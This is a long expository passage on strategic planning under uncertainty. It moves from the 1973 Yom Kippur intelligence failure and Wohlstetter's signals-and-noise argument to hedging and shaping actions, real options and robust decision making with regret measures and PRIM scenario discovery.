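In the weeks before the attack, Israel received much evidence that war was coming. King Hussein of Jordan warned the prime minister, Golda Meir, in person. Egypt and Syria massed forces along the front lines in numbers the commission describes as unprecedented. Soviet advisers' families left Syria, and on the night before the attack a highly placed Egyptian source warned the head of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service.

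Israeli military intelligence explained the troop movements as defensive in Syria and as an exercise in Egypt. The Times of Israel's *New Yom Kippur War testimony details the failures* describes how its director, Eli Ze'ira, was so certain of Egypt's intentions that he read preparations for war as "data of a drill". Egypt encouraged the mistake by keeping the attack secret from most of its own army. Two days beforehand, at least 93 percent of its officers did not know about it, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Over 93% of Egyptian officers did not know about Yom Kippur War*.

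The exercise was a good disguise because Egypt had held similar ones before. Suppose analysts had put the chance of war at 10 percent. If they thought Egypt was certain to mass troops before an attack, and 80 percent likely to mass them for an exercise if it was not going to attack, seeing the troops would raise the chance of war only to about 12 percent. The unprecedented size of the forces should have counted for more, since an ordinary exercise did not require it. The departure of the Soviet families was also hard to reconcile with an exercise, and Ze'ira later testified that it had troubled him because he had no clear explanation for it.

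On Friday 5 October, military intelligence began to lose confidence in its assessment, but it still called the probability of war "low" and even "lower than low". By then, five of the six senior analysts who covered Egypt and Syria thought war was certain or highly likely, but the leaders who received the assessments did not know this. At about 4.30 on Saturday morning, Ze'ira reported that war would begin at six that evening. It began at two in the afternoon, which left Israel nine and a half hours for a mobilisation that needed at least 48.

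Israelis still argue about who was to blame. The commission recommended removing Ze'ira and the chief of staff, David Elazar, but found that the defence minister had acted reasonably, and it praised Meir for ordering full mobilisation that morning. *A Revisionist View of the Intelligence Failure of the Yom Kippur War* (Oren, 2022) points out that Meir's own government had set up the commission that shaped the prevailing account. A later article, described in The Wilson Quarterly (2014), qualifies the commission's explanation by arguing that Israel's leaders put too much faith in a secret intelligence tool, the "special means of collection". If they expected it to warn them, its silence would have falsely reassured them unless someone was using it properly. The commission found that Ze'ira had been too cautious to take extra measures that might have revealed important information.

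Intelligence services should still have a conception. Oren, in *Was Groupthink Responsible for Israel's Surprise in the 1973 War*, notes that the word has become an insult in Israel, although planners cannot work without assumptions. Israeli intelligence could reasonably have believed in 1971 that Egypt was waiting for aircraft, but it also needed signposts that would show if Egypt stopped waiting.

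### Signals and noise

The historian Roberta Wohlstetter had described a similar failure a decade earlier, in a study of the 1941 Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor. Zarate and Sokolski (2009) summarise her argument in *Nuclear Heuristics*. The United States had plenty of relevant information but could not separate the signals, which pointed to the coming attack, from the much larger mass of noise, which pointed elsewhere. Some evidence suggested that Japan would attack Siberia, the Philippines or the Panama Canal. Signals that later looked like unmistakable warnings were ambiguous at the time, and there was good evidence for the wrong interpretations.

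Earlier alarms had also made the United States less alert, according to History News Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter*, and American planners found it hard to believe that Japan would start a war it could not hope to win. Israeli planners had the same trouble believing that Egypt would attack in 1973. In his foreword to the book, Schelling blamed "a poverty of expectations", meaning that planners concentrated on a few familiar dangers instead of the likely ones. Choosing signposts beforehand can help analysts pick out warnings from the noise, but only for dangers that someone has thought to list.

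In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), the political scientist Richard Betts argues that no reform will end failures of warning. He attributes the major ones mainly to the psychology of leaders, who often hear correct assessments and dismiss them. The evidence is also usually ambiguous, and organisations let their reforms decay. Betts thinks most proposed remedies either take too much of leaders' time or create new problems as they solve old ones.

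False alarms are one reason people discount warnings. The Israeli command thought an attack more likely in May 1973 than in October, but no attack came in May. According to Betts, Elazar lost credibility with his colleagues because he was among those who had been wrong, and he could not persuade them in October, when he was right. Even a correct warning can look like a false alarm if the enemy cancels the attack because it has lost the advantage of surprise.

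Overall accuracy is a poor measure of a warning system. Betts repeats a story about a British Foreign Office official who served from 1903 to 1950 and denied every year that war was coming. The official was wrong only twice, which is about 96 percent accuracy, but missed both world wars.

Betts's argument is a good reason to doubt any promise of certain warning. In 2007 he still wrote that "the best of intelligence systems will have big failures", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *In Print* (2007). But his argument does not show that warnings rarely work. He studied notorious failures, and successful warnings are harder to find because the disaster may never happen.

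### Fixed thresholds and independent monitors

Schelling observed that people often cannot rise to an occasion "until they are sure it is the occasion", which is usually too late. Planners can guard against this by fixing a trigger, a signpost value at which an agreed response begins. Israel could have decided to call up some of its reserves whenever the forces facing it reached a certain size, whatever the reason for the build-up. The Agranat Commission came close to such a rule when it criticised Elazar. It said he should have recommended partial mobilisation at the start of the week to keep Israel's forces in proportion to the enemy's, and extensive mobilisation by Friday morning, even if the enemy's intentions were still unclear.

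Such a rule causes more false alarms. If massed troops meant a 12 percent chance of war, about seven in eight mobilisations would be unnecessary. The rule would still be worthwhile if each mobilisation cost less than 12 percent of the loss it would prevent in a war, and calling up only some of the reserves would make this easier to achieve. But an enemy who learned the threshold could stay just below it, or hold exercises until the defenders grew tired of responding. A trigger can also fail because it is tied to the wrong signpost. Israel would not have mobilised if its trigger had been the arrival of long-range aircraft in Egypt.

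Another remedy is to have somebody independent watch the signposts. In Israel, military intelligence had promised to give warning and was also the only body that assessed whether a warning was due. The commission thought this monopoly had done serious harm. At Pearl Harbor, by contrast, the evidence was scattered among several agencies and nobody put it together. Correcting one of these faults risks creating the other.

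Independent bodies can also make the same mistake. After the October 1973 war, reformers proposed that Israel appoint a special intelligence adviser to the prime minister, strengthen the foreign ministry's research department and establish a central evaluation unit. Betts notes that the United States had counterparts to all three. Yet on 4 October a joint American intelligence report called a major war unlikely in the immediate future, and on the day of the attack another called a military adventure "suicidal" for Syria's president. *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War* (Marchio, 2023) reprints both assessments.

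Marchio also describes an American attempt to make disagreement compulsory. William Colby, the director of central intelligence, wanted an automatic challenge to the consensus, and his staff spent most of 1974 studying how to provide one. Most of the officials they interviewed opposed a formal devil's advocate. Some said that someone playing the role would take increasingly extreme positions, and that everyone would know it was a performance. Others asked what a policymaker should do with a dissenting view that the agencies did not believe. The staff found that managers were most willing to accept the versions least likely to have any effect, and the government never adopted the proposal.

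Several officials did support a narrower version, with a separate worst-case analysis when the majority thought an event unlikely but its consequences would be very serious. This would take less of leaders' time, and nobody would have to pretend to believe the minority view. It could also have exposed the most dangerous gap in Israel's preparations. The Agranat Commission found that the army had relied so completely on warning that it had no detailed plan for its regular forces to hold off a full attack on both fronts without the reserves.

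## Shaping actions and hedging actions

For Israel in 1973, a plan to hold both fronts without the reserves would have been a *hedging action*, while collecting more intelligence to make a warning more likely would have been a *shaping action*. Planners derive shaping actions (step 4) and hedging actions (step 5) differently, but in both steps they look for actions the organisation can take in the current planning cycle.

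### Deriving a shaping action

To find a shaping action, planners only need to know how an assumption could fail. Dewar and colleagues tell them to decide whether the failure would help or hurt the organisation, estimate how much control the organisation has over it, and look for ways to use that control. For example, to keep American long-range weapons effective, the Army should spend enough on research into countermeasures to precision guidance and stealth, and into ways to defeat those countermeasures. Dewar and colleagues admit that this may seem obvious, but the exercise shows how much the Army's doctrine depends on funding for this research.

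Sometimes an organisation wants its assumption to fail. Suppose a defending army expects the enemy to come by the northern road. As a hedge, its planners devise a defence of the southern road that would be much worse for the attacker. They may now prefer the enemy to come that way, in which case they should make the southern road look inviting. Planning the hedge has reversed the shaping action, so it can be worth revisiting step 4 after step 5.

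Some actions are hard to classify as shaping or hedging. Shell once tested its assumption that oil prices would stay high and began research on a cleaner, high-performance petrol that it could sell for more than ordinary petrol. Dewar and colleagues call this a shaping action because it would help to keep Shell's petrol prices up. But the research could not stop oil prices from falling, so it was a hedge against the failure of the assumption Shell was testing.

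### Treating a possible failure as certain

Hedging actions take more work because planners have to replan as though the assumption had already failed. They begin by describing a world in which it has failed and a believable path from the present to that world. They include only as much detail as the problem requires. Engineers who want to make long-range weapons effective again must know which enemy systems defeated those weapons, while officers rewriting doctrine mainly need to know what the army can no longer do.

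The planners then devise a response, which is a general idea of how the organisation would cope in that world and the main actions it would need to take. The response must suit that world and be achievable, but planners can keep several rival responses because they do not have to choose yet. Finally, they identify the hedging actions, which are the steps the organisation must take today to keep those responses possible. Comparing warning time with lead time shows which steps can wait.

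Pretending that the failure is certain helps planners think of responses to it, as Cornelius, Van de Putte and Romani (2005) explain in *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell*. Noah knew that it would rain for forty days and forty nights, so he could think of building an ark, which might never have occurred to him if a flood had been a remote possibility. Planners have to drop the pretence when they decide how much to spend, or they will pay for every hedge as if they were sure to need it.

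Dewar and colleagues report that, in business planning, more than six imagined worlds become unwieldy and fewer than three suggest a lack of creativity. According to Wilkinson and Kupers's *Living in the Futures* (2013), Shell's planners began with sets of six or seven scenarios and later used three, but managers tended to treat the middle one as the best guess. From 1989 the company normally used two. Two scenarios may be enough to make managers question their expectations, but an organisation with five vulnerable assumptions would still have to work out a response to each.

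### An Army without its main role abroad

One world in the Army 21 workshop began with the failure of the assumption that the Army would keep a primary role in maintaining global stability. In this world, American dominance fades slowly. Domestic pressures squeeze the budget, American industry becomes less competitive, multinational companies press for a new idea of the national interest, and the United Nations grows stronger. The UN still calls on the American navy and air force for peacekeeping, but it uses regional armies on land. The US Army keeps only a minor role overseas and a small share of the budget.

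The participants expected such an Army to do much more domestic work, such as fighting the drug trade, controlling civil disorder, policing the border, and training and educating civilians. They redesigned it in three parts:

- a combat force of three to five divisions that could still fight abroad
- a large body of reservists for domestic assistance and training programmes
- a group of full-time soldiers who would train and maintain the National Guard and the reserves

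Officers would rotate among all three parts. The participants set out each part's main missions and the actions needed to turn the existing Army into the new one.

The three-part force is a response to the Army losing its role abroad, and the Army would have been reckless to adopt it before then. The hedges would be early steps that keep the redesign possible. Dewar and colleagues do not list the workshop's hedges, but the Army could, for example, have tried the officer rotation in a few units while keeping its combat divisions. Because this world had no clear signpost, the Army could not count on a warning before it had to begin slow changes such as retraining officers.

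The participants also preferred this world to the present one, so they looked for shaping actions to help bring it about. Such actions were hard to find because the Army controls neither the UN nor the competitiveness of American industry. In the world of ineffective long-range weapons, by contrast, the Army could direct its own research.

### Shell and the Troll platform

Shell's planners saw that cheap Soviet gas could threaten the proposed Troll platform, and that oil prices could fall if OPEC, the exporting countries' cartel, lost its unity. According to Dewar and colleagues, Shell hedged because both developments were plausible. It worked harder to cut the cost of the platform. It also avoided investing too much in new oil fields or paying high prices for other oil companies, while its rivals were buying companies for their reserves. When oil prices fell, Shell could buy reserves for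 half of what they had cost six months earlier.

Shell also questioned whether oil prices, which had begun to swing widely, would settle again. Its planners imagined a world in which companies traded oil like any other commodity. A trading system for such a market usually takes years to design, so Shell started early and had one running by the time the price collapsed.

This account comes from Schwartz, who ran Shell's scenario team in the early 1980s and therefore had an interest in showing that its work was useful. Some details are also doubtful. Dewar and colleagues date Shell's restraint to the late 1970s and say oil prices had by then been high for nearly ten years, but the first great price rise came in 1973 and 1974.

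The cost-cutting is hard to attribute to a scenario. A history of the field by the Norwegian energy company Equinor cites a development plan that Shell's Norwegian subsidiary wrote in September 1986, when the collapse in oil prices was already reason enough to save money. Shell later simplified the platform by moving most of the gas processing ashore, but Oil & Gas Journal's *Shell Homes In on Troll Field Development* (1990) reports that the two designs would have cost about the same and that Shell chose the simpler one for safety. The Norwegian Offshore Directorate's *Still going strong* adds that processing the gas at sea would have made the structure too heavy to tow out. Shell may still have saved money in other ways. It did not abandon the project, and Oil & Gas Journal's *Pace-Setting Field Development Under Way Off Europe* put the expected cost of developing the eastern part of the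 field at $5 billion.

The claim that Shell's planners considered a fall in oil prices beforehand is better supported. Cornelius and colleagues, two of whom worked at Shell, write that the company's 1982 and 1984 scenarios included a sharp drop, and that one of them suggested a price of $18 a barrel by 1986 or 1987. Jefferson (2022), in *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition*, complains that the two senior planners before Schwartz did not prepare for the collapse soon enough. Jefferson, a former chief economist at Shell who is likewise describing his own success, says that the company's European organisation had foreseen the fall in a November 1979 scenario, and that he used it in 1981 to persuade the company not to expand its refineries.

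Managers do not always act on what their planners foresee. Wilkinson and Kupers interviewed almost every surviving veteran of Shell's scenario team and found that top management largely ignored the company's scenarios of economic growth and power shifts in the 1980s. Shell nearly shut down its scenario work at least three times.

Shell's scenario work also led it into a bad investment. A 1971 scenario included much more coal and nuclear power, and in 1973 the company bought half of Gulf General Atomics, which had a new type of reactor. Shell gave up its share in 1981 after concluding that it could not build the reactor profitably. Some of Jefferson's colleagues had seen as early as 1971 that nuclear plants would take a long time to build. A hedge is also a plan with load-bearing assumptions, so planners should test a large hedge the same way as the main plan.

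*Scenario Planning, Cognition, and Strategic Investment Decisions in a Turbulent Environment* (Vecchiato, 2019) is an outsider's assessment of Shell's ventures in Russia between 1994 and 2016. Shell's scenarios missed some major events but anticipated the Russian government's increasing intervention and the growing importance of gas and the pipelines and terminals that carry it. Vecchiato argues that anticipating these trends helped managers notice and respond to changes the scenarios had not foreseen. For almost a decade from 2009, Shell was the only foreign company producing and exporting gas from Russia. This is one company in one country, and the effect of the scenarios is hard to separate from that of Shell's early entry and large gas field. Vecchiato also quotes Paul Schoemaker, a leading writer on scenario planning, who had called the evidence for its effectiveness anecdotal.

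### Hedging now or waiting for a signpost

Suppose an organisation would lose 200 if an assumption failed, and a hedge costing 10 would halve that loss. A signpost gives usable warning in 60 percent of failures and never raises a false alarm. Let *p* be the probability that the assumption fails.

If the organisation hedges now, it pays 10 whatever happens and loses another 100 if the assumption fails, so its average cost is 10 + 100*p*. If it waits, it pays nothing unless the assumption fails. In 60 percent of failures it buys the hedge in time, and its total cost is 110. In the other 40 percent it loses the full 200. A failure therefore costs it 0.6 × 110 + 0.4 × 200 = 146 on average, and the average cost of waiting is 146*p*.

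The two costs are equal when 10 = 46*p*, so hedging now is better once *p* exceeds about 22 percent. Without a signpost, the organisation could only hedge now or do nothing, which costs 200*p*, and it should hedge once *p* exceeds 10 percent. The signpost makes it reasonable to postpone the hedge when *p* is between 10 and 22 percent.

The threshold depends heavily on the quality of the warning. If usable warning came in 90 percent of failures, hedging now would be better only when *p* exceeded about 53 percent. False alarms lower the threshold slightly, because an organisation that waits sometimes pays for a hedge it does not need. If the signpost also appeared in 10 percent of cases where the assumption held, the threshold would fall from 22 to 20 percent.

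A hedge often costs more after the warning, when others want it too. If the price rose from 10 to 40, the average cost of waiting would be 164*p* and the threshold would drop to about 16 percent. If the price rose to 100, the hedge would cost as much as it saved, so the warning would be worthless and the threshold would return to 10 percent. Shell's trading system would have cost more after the warning if its rivals had all been hiring traders and building systems at the same time.

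### Buying time with a smaller hedge

The organisation may also be able to pay for part of the hedge now. Suppose it spends 2 on designs and training, which lets it complete the hedge for another 8 after a warning. Because it can act faster, it can use the warning in 90 percent of failures instead of 60 percent. Its average cost is 2 + *p*(0.9 × 108 + 0.1 × 200), or 2 + 117.2*p*.

| Chance of failure | Do nothing | Hedge now | Wait for the signpost | Prepare now, finish after a warning |
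|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10.0 | 15.0 | 7.3 | 7.9 |
| 10% | 20.0 | 20.0 | 14.6 | 13.7 |
| 20% | 40.0 | 30.0 | 29.2 | 25.4 |
| 30% | 60.0 | 40.0 | 43.8 | 37.2 |
| 50% | 100.0 | 60.0 | 73.0 | 60.6 |

Preparing now is the cheapest choice if the chance of failure is between about 7 and 47 percent. Two advisers who estimate that chance at 10 and 40 percent would disagree about whether to buy the full hedge immediately, but both would support preparing now.

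Economists call this arrangement a *real option*, which is the right, but not the obligation, to make an investment later. The idea comes from the pricing of financial options, which give their owner the right to buy or sell a security at a fixed price. Cornelius and colleagues point out that a company that invests in a project gives up the chance to wait for information that might have changed its decision. If it cannot recover the money, losing that chance is part of the cost of investing now. The organisation in the example risks only 2 before it learns more.

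Cornelius and colleagues illustrate this with a company that finds gas off West Africa in the mid-1990s. American gas prices averaged $2.00 per million British thermal units between 1991 and 1999, too low to pay for liquefying the gas and shipping it to the United States. Using a conventional valuation, the company would have rejected the project. But prices averaged $4.60 from 2000 to early 2005, and a company that had kept the option to develop the field could have profited. Cornelius and colleagues suggest that scenarios could have helped the company anticipate the change. However, they chose the example after prices had risen, so it shows how much an option can be worth but not how often options pay off.

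Financial formulas are of limited help in pricing such options because they usually require a traded asset whose price moves with the project's value, and an estimate of how widely that price will vary. Cornelius and colleagues propose using scenarios to provide information that past prices cannot. The simple comparison above does not need these formulas, but people may still dispute its estimates.

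### When a hedge invites the failure

An opponent may respond to a hedge, whereas clearing a space indoors for a picnic has no effect on whether it rains. Dewar and colleagues give the example of someone confronted by a wild animal. The right shaping action is to stand still and look fierce. Backing away would be a hedge because it gives the person a head start if the animal charges, but it may also provoke the charge.

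The damage can easily outweigh the benefit. In the earlier example, with a 20 percent chance of failure, hedging now costs 30 on average and doing nothing costs 40. If other people's reaction to the hedge raises the chance of failure to 30 percent, the average cost of hedging rises to 40, which cancels the benefit. Any larger increase leaves the organisation worse off than it would have been without the hedge.

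Dewar and colleagues recommend preparing such hedges in absolute secrecy or waiting to prepare them openly until signposts show that the shaping actions are failing. An army can keep a contingency plan secret, but it can hardly hide the withdrawal of several divisions from an ally's territory, and waiting may leave too little time to prepare. Planners could also look for a hedge that resembles ordinary business or strengthens the shaping action. Fortifying a second line of defence, for instance, limits the damage from a breakthrough and may also make an attack less attractive.

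Shaping actions can backfire too if they come at the wrong time. Dewar and colleagues suggest that establishing diplomatic relations with Latvia might have helped break up the Soviet Union, but could have been counterproductive before serious cracks had appeared. In that case, planners would use the signpost to decide when to start shaping.

### Hedges that drain the main plan

Money spent on hedges is not available for the main plan, which may then fail for lack of funds even if all its assumptions hold. In the Force XXI study, Dewar and colleagues describe funding every alternative as an extreme way of dealing with uncertainty. During the Second World War the United States fully funded three approaches to building an atomic bomb, one with plutonium and two with uranium. Dewar and colleagues write that funding every alternative has only limited use when budgets are shrinking and the need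 is less urgent.

The Project on Defense Alternatives goes further and accuses "uncertainty hawks" of using uncertainty to justify high military spending. It traces this way of thinking to work at RAND in the late 1980s.

RAND replies that planners should not do everything on their list, since many actions can wait and leaders make the final choice. This limits the number of hedges but not their total cost, because ten hedges may each look worthwhile when the organisation can afford only three.

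Leaders can deal with this by comparing each hedge with the best other use of the money. In the earlier example, at a 25 percent chance of failure, hedging now costs 35 on average and waiting costs 36.5, so an organisation that spends 10 now saves only 1.5. If the same 10 would produce benefits worth 12 in the main plan, the organisation should wait. At a 50 percent chance, hedging now saves 13, so the main plan would have to offer much more to justify waiting.

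### Token hedges

An organisation can also spend too little on hedging. It may acknowledge a danger, pay for a small study or a committee, and tell its critics that it has prepared. Suppose a token hedge costs 1 and reduces the loss from 200 to 198. It is worth buying only if the assumption has more than a 50 percent chance of failing, whereas the hedge that costs 10 is better than doing nothing once that chance exceeds 10 percent.

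The Force XXI study offers a way to detect this. Dewar and colleagues argue that an organisation reveals its real assumptions only when it decides what to do. If the Army writes that Russia could become a superpower again but does nothing, it is assuming something quite different about Russia than if it keeps paying for heavy forces, nuclear weapons and a presence in Europe. They found that the Force XXI concept said operations other than war would need many soldiers but included no action to provide them. The concept's developers confirmed that they had discussed the problem but had not settled on a solution.

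A reviewer can also check whether the budget includes the early steps that each response requires. Even a small sum can be worthwhile, as the preparation that cost 2 was, because it let the organisation use more of its warnings. The reviewer should therefore ask how much sooner the spending would let the organisation act, or how much it would reduce the loss. Leaders may also decide to accept a risk and spend nothing. If they record that decision, the next planning staff will know that the organisation has no protection against that risk.

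## Robust decision making: testing a plan against thousands of futures

Robust decision making uses a computer to test a plan against the combinations of failures that assumption-based planning mostly leaves aside.

The method grew out of work at RAND in the early 1990s. Lempert and Popper recall that they were separately studying climate change and eastern Europe's move from communism to market economies. Their colleague Steve Bankes, a computer scientist, was asking how imperfect computer models could still inform policy. The three published their first complete application of the method to long-term policy in 2003 and named Dewar's assumption-based planning as one of its inspirations.

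### Uncertainties, levers, relationships and measures

In robust decision making, analysts want a model that can produce many different futures, most of which will never happen. Analysts usually build a model to predict the future and then choose the plan that does best in it. Lempert and colleagues would rather include some implausible futures than leave out an important one, because planners can examine and discard a strange result but will never see a future that the model cannot produce.

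The analysts begin by sorting what they know into four groups, known by the letters XLRM.

| Element | Meaning | Examples from the 2003 study |
|---|---|---|
| X: exogenous uncertainties | Factors outside the planners' control | Economic growth, the cost of reducing pollution, how much pollution the environment can absorb |
| L: policy levers | Actions the planners could take | Policies that cut pollution per unit of output |
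| R: relationships | How uncertainties and actions together produce outcomes | Equations linking the economy, population and environment |
| M: measures | Standards for judging the outcomes | Improvements in income, length of life and environmental quality, combined in four ways |

The relationships in a model may be as uncertain as the numbers. If two schools of economists disagree about how growth responds to a tax, the analysts can run the model with each version.

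Next, the analysts set a plausible range for each uncertainty and draw a sample of futures from those ranges. They have to sample because even 20 uncertainties with three values each would give about 3.5 billion combinations. A common technique, Latin hypercube sampling, divides each range into as many slices as there are runs and takes one value from each slice, so a few thousand runs cover the whole range of every uncertainty.

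The analysts test each plan in these futures, revise it where it does badly or add a new plan, and test again. They stop when they run out of time or ideas, or when the planners can accept the failures that are left. The analysts then set out the trade-offs between the remaining plans, and the planners choose among them.

*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) describes an early example. In 2000, Robalino and Lempert compared a carbon tax, a subsidy for energy-efficient technology, and a combination of the two. They fixed the well-known values, such as the amount of carbon dioxide in the air before industrialisation, and gave each of the others a range. A search algorithm picked 1,611 combinations of values to represent the rest. The combined policy could do better than the tax alone if people's preferences varied and either the technology became cheaper as more people used it or people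 learned about it by adopting it.

### Regret

To compare plans across very different futures, analysts often use *regret*, the gap between a plan's result in a given future and the result of the best available plan in that future. For plan *j* in future *f*,

regret(*j*, *f*) = max over all plans *k* of performance(*k*, *f*) − performance(*j*, *f*).

Suppose there are three plans and three futures. The table gives each plan's result, with its regret in brackets.

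| | Future 1 | Future 2 | Future 3 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 100 (0) | 20 (70) | 10 (30) | 70 |
| Plan B | 30 (70) | 90 (0) | 40 (0) | 70 |
| Plan C | 80 (20) | 70 (20) | 35 (5) | 20 |

Plan C is not the best plan in any future, but it is never far behind the best, so by this standard it is the most robust. Regret also allows for futures in which every plan does badly. Plan C scores only 35 in the third future, but no plan scores more than 40 there. A plan can therefore have low regret and still do badly, so planners need to look at both its regret and its score.

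The 2003 study also uses relative regret, which divides the regret by the best available result. Falling $100 short matters more when the best plan would have earned $200 than when it would have earned $1 million.

A plan's regret depends on which other plans are on the list. Suppose someone proposes plan D, which yields 160 in the first future and nothing in the other two. Plan C is now 80 behind the best plan in the first future, while plan A's largest regret is still 70. Plan D's own largest regret is 90, so nobody would choose it by this standard, but adding it makes A look more robust than C. Analysts should check whether their ranking depends on a plan that nobody would adopt.

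### A century of growth and pollution

Lempert and colleagues asked what policymakers could do in the near term to secure both economic growth and a healthy environment throughout the twenty-first century. They adapted a simple published model called Wonderland, which divides the world into a rich North and a poorer South. Much depended on the decoupling rate, which is how fast innovation reduces the pollution from each unit of output. If the economy grows by 3 percent a year and the decoupling rate is 2 percent, pollution grows by about 1 percent a year.

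Lempert and colleagues first tested 16 fixed plans, each of which raised the decoupling rate by 0, 1, 2 or 4 percentage points in the North and by one of the same amounts in the South. One of them, Slight Speed-Up, added one point in each region. They tried it in three futures modelled on the Global Scenario Group's well-known stories about the coming century. In "Conventional Worlds" present trends continue, in "Barbarization" society breaks down, and in "Great Transition" people adopt new values. Slight Speed-Up had little or no regret on all four measures in all three futures.

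A planner who relied on those three stories would have had good reason to adopt Slight Speed-Up. But when the analysts varied growth and decoupling more widely, the plan failed badly, on the measure that counted the environment and the whole world, in futures where the economy grew faster than decoupling could offset. Some of these futures differed only slightly from the version of Barbarization that the plan had handled well. A more drastic plan, Crash Effort, did well in many of them but wasted money in futures where pollution would have fallen anyway. Each of the 16 plans failed under some conditions.

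Since no fixed amount of effort suited every future, the analysts turned to plans that adjust. One of these, No Increase, set a target for 2010 that decoupling keep pace with economic growth in both regions, whatever policies that required. It looked robust until they had a computer search for its worst case from 500 random starting points. They threw out results with implausible populations. In the worst future that remained, reducing pollution in the South cost about ten times as much as past experience suggested, and the environment could absorb nearly ten times the current level of pollution. No Increase therefore wrecked the Southern economy for little environmental benefit. It scored −7 percent on the worldwide environmental measure, while the best plan scored 6 percent, so its regret was 13 points.

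This suggested a limit on costs, so the next plan, Safety Valve, kept the target but relaxed it whenever the annual cost in a region exceeded 1 percent of that region's output. The analysts tested Safety Valve in 2,278 futures, and its regret exceeded 2 percent in only 51. In the worst one they found, people in the South were very sensitive to environmental damage. Safety Valve let pollution grow because cleaning up was expensive, and waves of disease followed. It scored −10 percent in that future, where even the best plan scored −2 percent.

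The analysts could have devised another plan for these cases, perhaps one with better public health, but Wonderland contained no health or education policies. Lempert and colleagues present the study as a demonstration of the method rather than as advice on the environment, and RAND colleagues stood in for the governments and campaigners. The study shows that testing can improve a plan, since each failure led to a specific revision, but Wonderland was simple enough to make the revisions easy to find.

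### Why probabilities come last

In conventional decision analysis, experts first supply probabilities, which analysts then use to calculate the best plan. In robust decision making, analysts first narrow the choice of plans, then ask what someone would have to believe to prefer one of those remaining.

The three plans in the table show why this helps. Let *p* be the probability of the first future, and suppose the other two are equally likely. The expected regrets are:

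- Plan A: 50(1 − *p*)
- Plan B: 70*p*
- Plan C: 20*p* + 12.5(1 − *p*)

Plan A has a lower expected regret than plan C only when *p* is above about 65 percent, and plan B does only when *p* is below 20 percent. Two advisers who put *p* at 30 and 60 percent can therefore agree on plan C without agreeing on *p*. If their estimates are 60 and 75 percent, they still disagree about the plan, but they know they only need to settle whether *p* is above about 65 percent. If they had started with probabilities, they might have spent months trying to agree on an exact figure that wouldn't have changed their choice. This approach saves much more time when there are dozens of uncertainties instead of one.

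Lempert and colleagues did the same for Safety Valve. They looked for the plan with the lowest average regret in the 51 futures where Safety Valve failed, and found one with looser targets, enforced at any cost. They calculated that each of those 51 futures would have to be nearly ten times as likely as each of the remaining futures before a planner should switch to that plan.

That ratio is easier to interpret when converted to a probability. If each failure is ten times as likely as each success, the failures together have a probability of 510/(2,227 + 510), or about 19 percent. If all the futures were equally likely, the figure would be 2 percent. A planner choosing between these two plans should therefore keep Safety Valve unless the combined probability of the failures is close to one in five. No scientist can supply that probability, but officials can at least discuss whether it is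 above or below 19 percent.

### Scenario discovery

Once planners know that a plan fails in 51 futures, they need to find out what those futures have in common. *Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms* (Bryant, 2009) describes *scenario discovery*, which uses algorithms to identify the conditions that may lead to unacceptable results, so that planners can prepare hedges. The lecture *Scenario discovery* (2025) repeats a complaint about ordinary scenarios, that people often see the choice of them as arbitrary or biased. Scenario discovery addresses this complaint by drawing its scenarios from the futures in which the plan fails.

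One widely used algorithm is PRIM, the patient rule induction method. It comes from *Bump hunting in high-dimensional data*, a 1999 statistics paper by Friedman and Fisher that the RAND team cites in *A General, Analytic Method for Generating Robust Strategies and Narrative Scenarios*. Analysts first label each run a success or a failure, using a threshold such as a regret of 2 percent. PRIM begins with a "box" that contains every future. It tries cutting a thin slice from the top or bottom of each uncertainty's range, and makes the cut that leaves the highest proportion of failures in the box. Then it repeats this with the smaller box. The method is called "patient" because each cut is small.

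Suppose 200 of 1,000 futures are failures, so the first box contains 20 percent failures. Removing the 50 futures with the lowest costs would take out only 2 failures and raise the proportion of failures to 198 in 950, or 20.8 percent. Removing the 50 with the fastest growth would take out 15 failures and lower the proportion to 19.5 percent. PRIM would make the first cut.

After many cuts, the box might hold 150 futures, 120 of which are failures. Analysts judge it by two figures:

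- Coverage is the share of all failures that the box contains: 120 of 200, or 60 percent.
- Density is the share of futures in the box that are failures: 120 of 150, or 80 percent.

A larger box usually has higher coverage and lower density. One with 300 futures and 170 failures would have 85 percent coverage and 57 percent density. According to the documentation for TMIP-EMAT, a software package for transport planners, its search returns a series of boxes with different balances of coverage and density, so the analyst can choose among them. Analysts also prefer a box that restricts only two or three uncertainties, because planners can remember and watch for "high costs and slow decoupling" but not a list of twelve conditions. They can run the algorithm again on the futures outside the smaller box to look for a second group among the remaining 80 failures.

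A box of this kind is a load-bearing assumption stated in numbers, and it can combine several conditions that are harmless separately. It can also serve as a signpost if planners can observe the conditions early enough. The signpost's hit rate is then the box's coverage, 60 percent, and its false-alarm rate is the share of successes that fall inside the box, 30 of 800, or about 4 percent. These rates apply to the simulated futures. A density of 80 percent does not mean that the real plan has an 80 percent chance of failing when the conditions appear, because the analysts did not sample the futures by likelihood.

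PRIM works less well when failure depends on the relation between two uncertainties. Slight Speed-Up failed where growth exceeded decoupling. On a chart of growth against decoupling, these failures fill a triangle, which PRIM's boxes fit badly because their sides are parallel to the axes. If the futures are spread evenly over a square chart and the failures fill the half below the diagonal, the largest box containing only failures covers half of them. Analysts can fix this by adding a new variable, growth minus decoupling. Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support*, describe scenario discovery that uses principal component algorithms, which build such combined variables automatically. However, a combination of five variables may mean little to the people who have to watch for it.

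Algorithms can also search for plans. In the 2003 study, people thought of every revision themselves. *On Considering Robustness in the Search Phase of Robust Decision Making* (Bartholomew and Kwakkel, 2020) compares three ways of automating this step: designing plans for one reference future, for several, or for robustness across a large set of futures.

### Futures the model cannot produce

A model that leaves out epidemics will not produce one, even in a million runs. This is the most serious limit on the method, because a plan that has passed thousands of tests looks safe, even though the number of tests is no evidence about anything the model leaves out.

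A more detailed model does not solve the problem. Lempert and colleagues considered using International Futures, a respected simulation of 162 countries, instead of the much cruder Wonderland. But its equations were based on the assumption that markets and prices would keep working throughout the century. It could not produce a breakdown like Barbarization under any policy, so they could not use it to test whether a policy would prevent one.

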